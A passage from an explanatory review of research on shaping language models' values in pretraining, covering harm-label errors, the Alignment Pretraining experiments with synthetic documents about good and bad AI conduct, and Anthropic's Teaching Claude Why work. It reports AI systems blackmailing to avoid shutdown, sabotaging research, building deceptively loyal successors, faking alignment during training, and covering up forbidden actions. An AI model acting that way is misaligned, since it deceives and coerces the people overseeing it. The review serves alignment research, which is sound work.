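The account of the brain is also a hypothesis. Byrnes thinks it is largely unknown how innate circuits produce social feelings such as compassion and guilt, which are probably the most relevant to harm. People with nearly the same innate signals also grow up with very different values, so the signals can't determine values by themselves.

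### Mistakes and opinions in the labels

Harm classifiers sometimes flag harmless text. Maini and colleagues describe several such mistakes by models they tried while choosing a scorer. One model gave a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4 out of 5 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Another gave a page of Christmas worksheets for small children a 3 for illegal activity. The scorers they chose were more reliable, but taking the higher of two scores makes false alarms more common. If its labels included these false alarms, SafeBeam would steer a model away from some harmless subjects.

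Other labels reflect opinions about what is harmful. Under Maini and colleagues' scoring rules, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs is enough for a score of 2, as is mild medical advice without a professional's endorsement. The fire department's warning about bleach might well get at least a 1. Their example of a 4 is a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government, which a dissident under a dictatorship could have written. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing supposedly toxic text can amplify social biases. Tagging keeps the text, but if a classifier wrongly flags a group's way of speaking, the model learns to treat it as bad.

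The usual tests are poor at catching these errors. Korbak and colleagues scored their models' output with the same programs that tagged the training text, so an insult the classifier missed when tagging would also count as harmless in the results. Sam and colleagues' probes had to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's judgements, and Maini and colleagues built their tags to imitate the same model. A high probe score therefore shows agreement with GPT-4o-mini, including on any cases it gets wrong.

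Mistakes in pretraining labels are also expensive to correct. A developer who changes the rules for preference training can repeat that stage alone, but Castillo and colleagues point out that one who later needs different pretraining tags has to restart training from the beginning. Partly for this reason, they chose hundreds of general features instead of a few tags.

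## Pretraining on text about how AI systems behave

A developer can also try to shape a model's values through the content of its training text, without any labels. The web contains many descriptions of how AI systems behave, from stories about machines that turn against people to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. If a model learns from this text what AI systems are like, it may act that way when someone addresses it as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* describes the first controlled test of this idea.

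### Good and bad examples

The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. This second stage, called midtraining, included multiple-choice questions so that the models would recognise the format of the tests. The four main models differed only in their text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove nearly everything about AI, which discarded 9.3% of the web text. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents, about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved well in one model's invented documents and badly in the other's.

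The documents are based on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.5 used blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety to write 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it share the developers' goals or make it appear to follow those goals while being loyal to the AI's own.

For the 2,671 questions based on articles, language models wrote nearly 15 million documents about AIs in similar situations, in the form of news reports, research papers, lectures and science fiction. Each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI made the good choice and about as many in which it made the bad one, with its reasons for rejecting the alternative. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents.

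The researchers also made versions in which the documents appeared only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Both used about 500 million tokens of documents, less than a tenth as many as the main versions did. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
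|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67% | 60% |
| Bad examples at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Good examples in midtraining | 6% | 4% |
| Good examples at the end | 1% | 1% |

The two sets of documents covered the same situations in the same styles and differed mainly in what the AI did. The gap between 6% and 67% in midtraining must therefore come mostly from the content rather than from extra text about AI in general. Caruana's driving experiment used shuffled labels for the same purpose.

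The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary web text had the strongest bias towards one position, so some of its 45% score may reflect that bias rather than a preference for misaligned actions.

Adding the documents late had a larger effect on these scores than spreading more than ten times as many throughout training. The researchers have no clear explanation. Adding them late is also convenient because a developer can start with an existing model and revise the documents without repeating all of pretraining.

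The good examples seem to reduce general ability modestly. After post-training, the average score on seven tests was 49 for the model with ordinary text, 45 for the one with good examples throughout, and 47 for both late versions. Some individual scores fell further, such as from 66 to 55 on a test of physical common sense. But the model with bad examples throughout averaged 46 and scored 54 on the same test, so the good conduct in the examples is unlikely to have caused the drop. Random variation may account for part of it, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

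### From statements about AI to the model's own choices

The proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which a model learns information from its training text and applies it to a prompt that does not contain it. Suppose a model trains on thousands of documents describing AI systems that accept being shut down, and a later prompt begins "You are an AI" and describes a planned shutdown. The prompt contains none of those documents, but the word "AI" connects it to what the model learned from them.

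This can be written as an average over the kinds of character that the model might take an AI to be:

P(misaligned | prompt) = Σ P(misaligned | character) · P(character | prompt).

Suppose there are only two characters, a schemer who chooses the misaligned action 90% of the time and a dutiful assistant who never does. If the model assigns them equal probability, it chooses the misaligned action 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. If new documents reduce the schemer's probability to 10%, the rate falls to 9%. The model could still write a convincing schemer if someone asked for one.

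Conditional training uses a tag in the prompt to select one part of the mixture, whereas documents about AI change the mixture itself for the character that the finished assistant will play. These documents can therefore affect behaviour even when the prompt contains no tag, as a disposition must.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this account. In its experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was put in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Apparently, post-training had tied the model's good conduct to the Claude character, and under other names it relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

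However, a general opinion of AI can't fully explain the effect. In another version of the experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories had far less effect than the targeted documents, even though they contained more tokens. The researchers suggest this is because most of the text was plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't generalise from small kindnesses to high-stakes decisions.

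The effect also looks narrow on personality questionnaires. The good examples lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness, and most of the differences disappeared after post-training. The 6% on questions without matching documents shows that the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the same model wrote all the questions, in the same format and on related subjects, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation.

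### Choosing a letter

All the main scores come from models choosing between two written options. The models did not use tools, work through a long task or have a chance to deceive anyone. A model can learn which answer people expect from an AI but might still act differently. The researchers acknowledge that their tests measure tendencies rather than the ability to carry out a harmful plan, which models of this size largely lack.

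One result suggests that the scenario questions measure more than whether a model knows the expected answer. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, the models became misaligned more broadly in open conversation, as in other work on emergent misalignment. They also chose the misaligned option much more often on the scenario questions.

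In the same experiment, pretraining on good examples did not consistently protect models against this fine-tuning. When the researchers asked one of these models what it would do as ruler of the world, it recommended "absolute censorship".

### What remained after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million conversations and then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows their misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. For the last column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

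| Text about AI in pretraining | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 45% | 42% |
| Bad examples at the end | 46% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining | 24% | 14% |
| Good examples at the end | 15% | 9% |

Without the instruction, the advantage of good examples throughout fell from 36 percentage points to 22, which is still large. The models still differed after identical post-training, which most studies of labels have not tested.

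Examples added late lost more of their effect. The model trained on them only in midtraining went from 6% to 24%, which gives some support for starting early. But adding them at the very end worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and Sam and colleagues' study of when to introduce safety measures also found no simple advantage to starting earliest.

Surprisingly, a model trained on the bad examples throughout ended up better than the one trained on ordinary web text, while models given them late ended up worse. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to suppress. That doesn't explain why the model trained on bad examples throughout had already begun to improve in midtraining, when it was still learning from them.

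Also, the safety data used in post-training mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test questions were about AIs that deceive people or seek power. More relevant post-training might have closed the gap. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that wasn't part of the experiment, scored 17% without the instruction and 8% with it. It differs in too many ways for a fair comparison, but it shows that a model can reach such scores without these documents.

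The researchers suggest that starting post-training with good tendencies might help even if post-training could produce the same scores without them. A model might otherwise pick up a wrong goal early in post-training, realise it is being trained, and behave well only to stop developers from changing that goal. A model that began close to the intended values would have less reason to do this. The researchers did not test this idea.

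### Whether models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why pretrained tendencies might last. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining text and D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each. If l is the amount of new training data relative to D₂, their theorem says that, up to a constant factor,

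dγ₂/dl ≈ k · dγ₁/dl, where k = |D₁|/|D₂|.

With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data, k is 1,000. A little new data would then damage what the model learned from the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as it would damage what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more. But the theorem describes a model that fits all the data at once, so it doesn't directly describe fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining and usually includes none of the earlier text.

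Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the good examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall then slowed, as if the models had returned to their pretrained behavior. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

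In this test, the new examples pushed the models in the same direction that pretraining supposedly pulls them, so the test cannot separate the two effects. *Alignment Pretraining* separates them by training its finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions unrelated to alignment. The models stayed about as misaligned as they had been after post-training and did not move back towards their base models' scores.

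This is reassuring for developers, but it isn't what the theory predicts. The good examples also did little to stop harmful advice in the fine-tuning data from changing the model, although they far outnumbered it. Tendencies from pretraining seem to survive later training that is mostly unrelated to them, but to weaken under training that pushes against them.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has used a similar approach on much more capable models. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be shut down learns from company emails that the person responsible for the shutdown is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 and measured misconduct across three such dilemmas.

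| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the training looks quite unlike the test. This training also improved results on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct, while training on near copies of the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near copies, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

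The reasons given in the advice mattered. A model had rewritten each answer to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, so discussing ethical problems alone would have achieved little.

Another experiment was closer to pretraining than the advice, which consisted of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that followed it, and then on ordinary conversations. The stories described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large collection of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

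The success of these stories seems to conflict with the failure of the rewritten novels. Claude is a much stronger model, which may help it apply a story's principle to new situations, and these stories explained the AI's reasons at length. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what such stories need to contain. Their baseline model also skipped the document stage, so a control trained on equally long documents about something else, or about badly behaved AIs, would show more clearly how much the content contributed.

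The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Training that rewards a model only for finishing tasks would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

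The model also seemed to have learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it. It answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what it believed itself, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. Elsewhere on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers report that training on documents only sometimes gives a model genuine beliefs.

### A less optimistic view from the same company

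Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts can both be right. In tests on a few fictional dilemmas and one set of audits, Kutasov and colleagues found that some data generalised much better than other data. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from a team that investigates what goes wrong in real use. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In July, Anthropic had also described models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

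Anthropic had by then used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The methods may well have improved those models. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test, but such a score is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will behave when it has real tools and an unfamiliar task.

### Labels compared with content

The results so far don't show whether labels or content work better. Maini and colleagues tested whether a model would help a user do harm, while *Alignment Pretraining* tested what an AI would do on its own initiative. The models also differed in size and post-training.

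A fair comparison would train four models on the same web text, adding tags for one, documents for another, both for a third and neither for the fourth. All four would need the same number of training tokens and the same post-training, and each would need several runs. The tags and documents would have to cover the same subject, since a tag for insults can't be expected to teach a model to accept being shut down. Someone who had seen neither the tags nor the documents should write the tests, which should include long tasks with tools. The models trained with tags should be tested without a tag in the prompt.

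The computation used to prepare the data should also count. By the usual rule of thumb, having a 32-billion-parameter model write all 5.5 billion tokens of good examples would take about 1.5% of the computation used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model, not counting any reasoning before it wrote. Having an eight-billion-parameter model read and label all 550 billion training tokens would take about 39%. A classifier with 100 million parameters would need only 0.5%, but would probably make more mistakes.

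Even this comparison would involve different amounts of information, because a tag adds a single judgement to a passage, while a new document can describe a situation, an action and the reasons for it. To separate the form of the judgement from its content, researchers could prepare two versions of a story in which an AI lies to its developer, one with a "bad" token in front and the other with a paragraph at the end explaining why the lie was wrong. If the explanation worked better on new situations, that would support Kutasov and colleagues' view that reasons matter more than examples of correct behaviour.

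Some experiments have combined labels with specially written documents. Maini and colleagues did this with a harm tag and O'Brien and colleagues with a quarantine token, so neither experiment shows what the label would have done alone.

*Alignment Pretraining* also includes a small test of this kind. The researchers wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new special token, and added them to midtraining. When the prompt told the model it was this character, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. However, its training data had also been filtered to remove most discussion of AI, and that filtering alone had lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so the stories may have added little. The researchers suggest repeating the test with stories based on the same scenarios as their successful documents.
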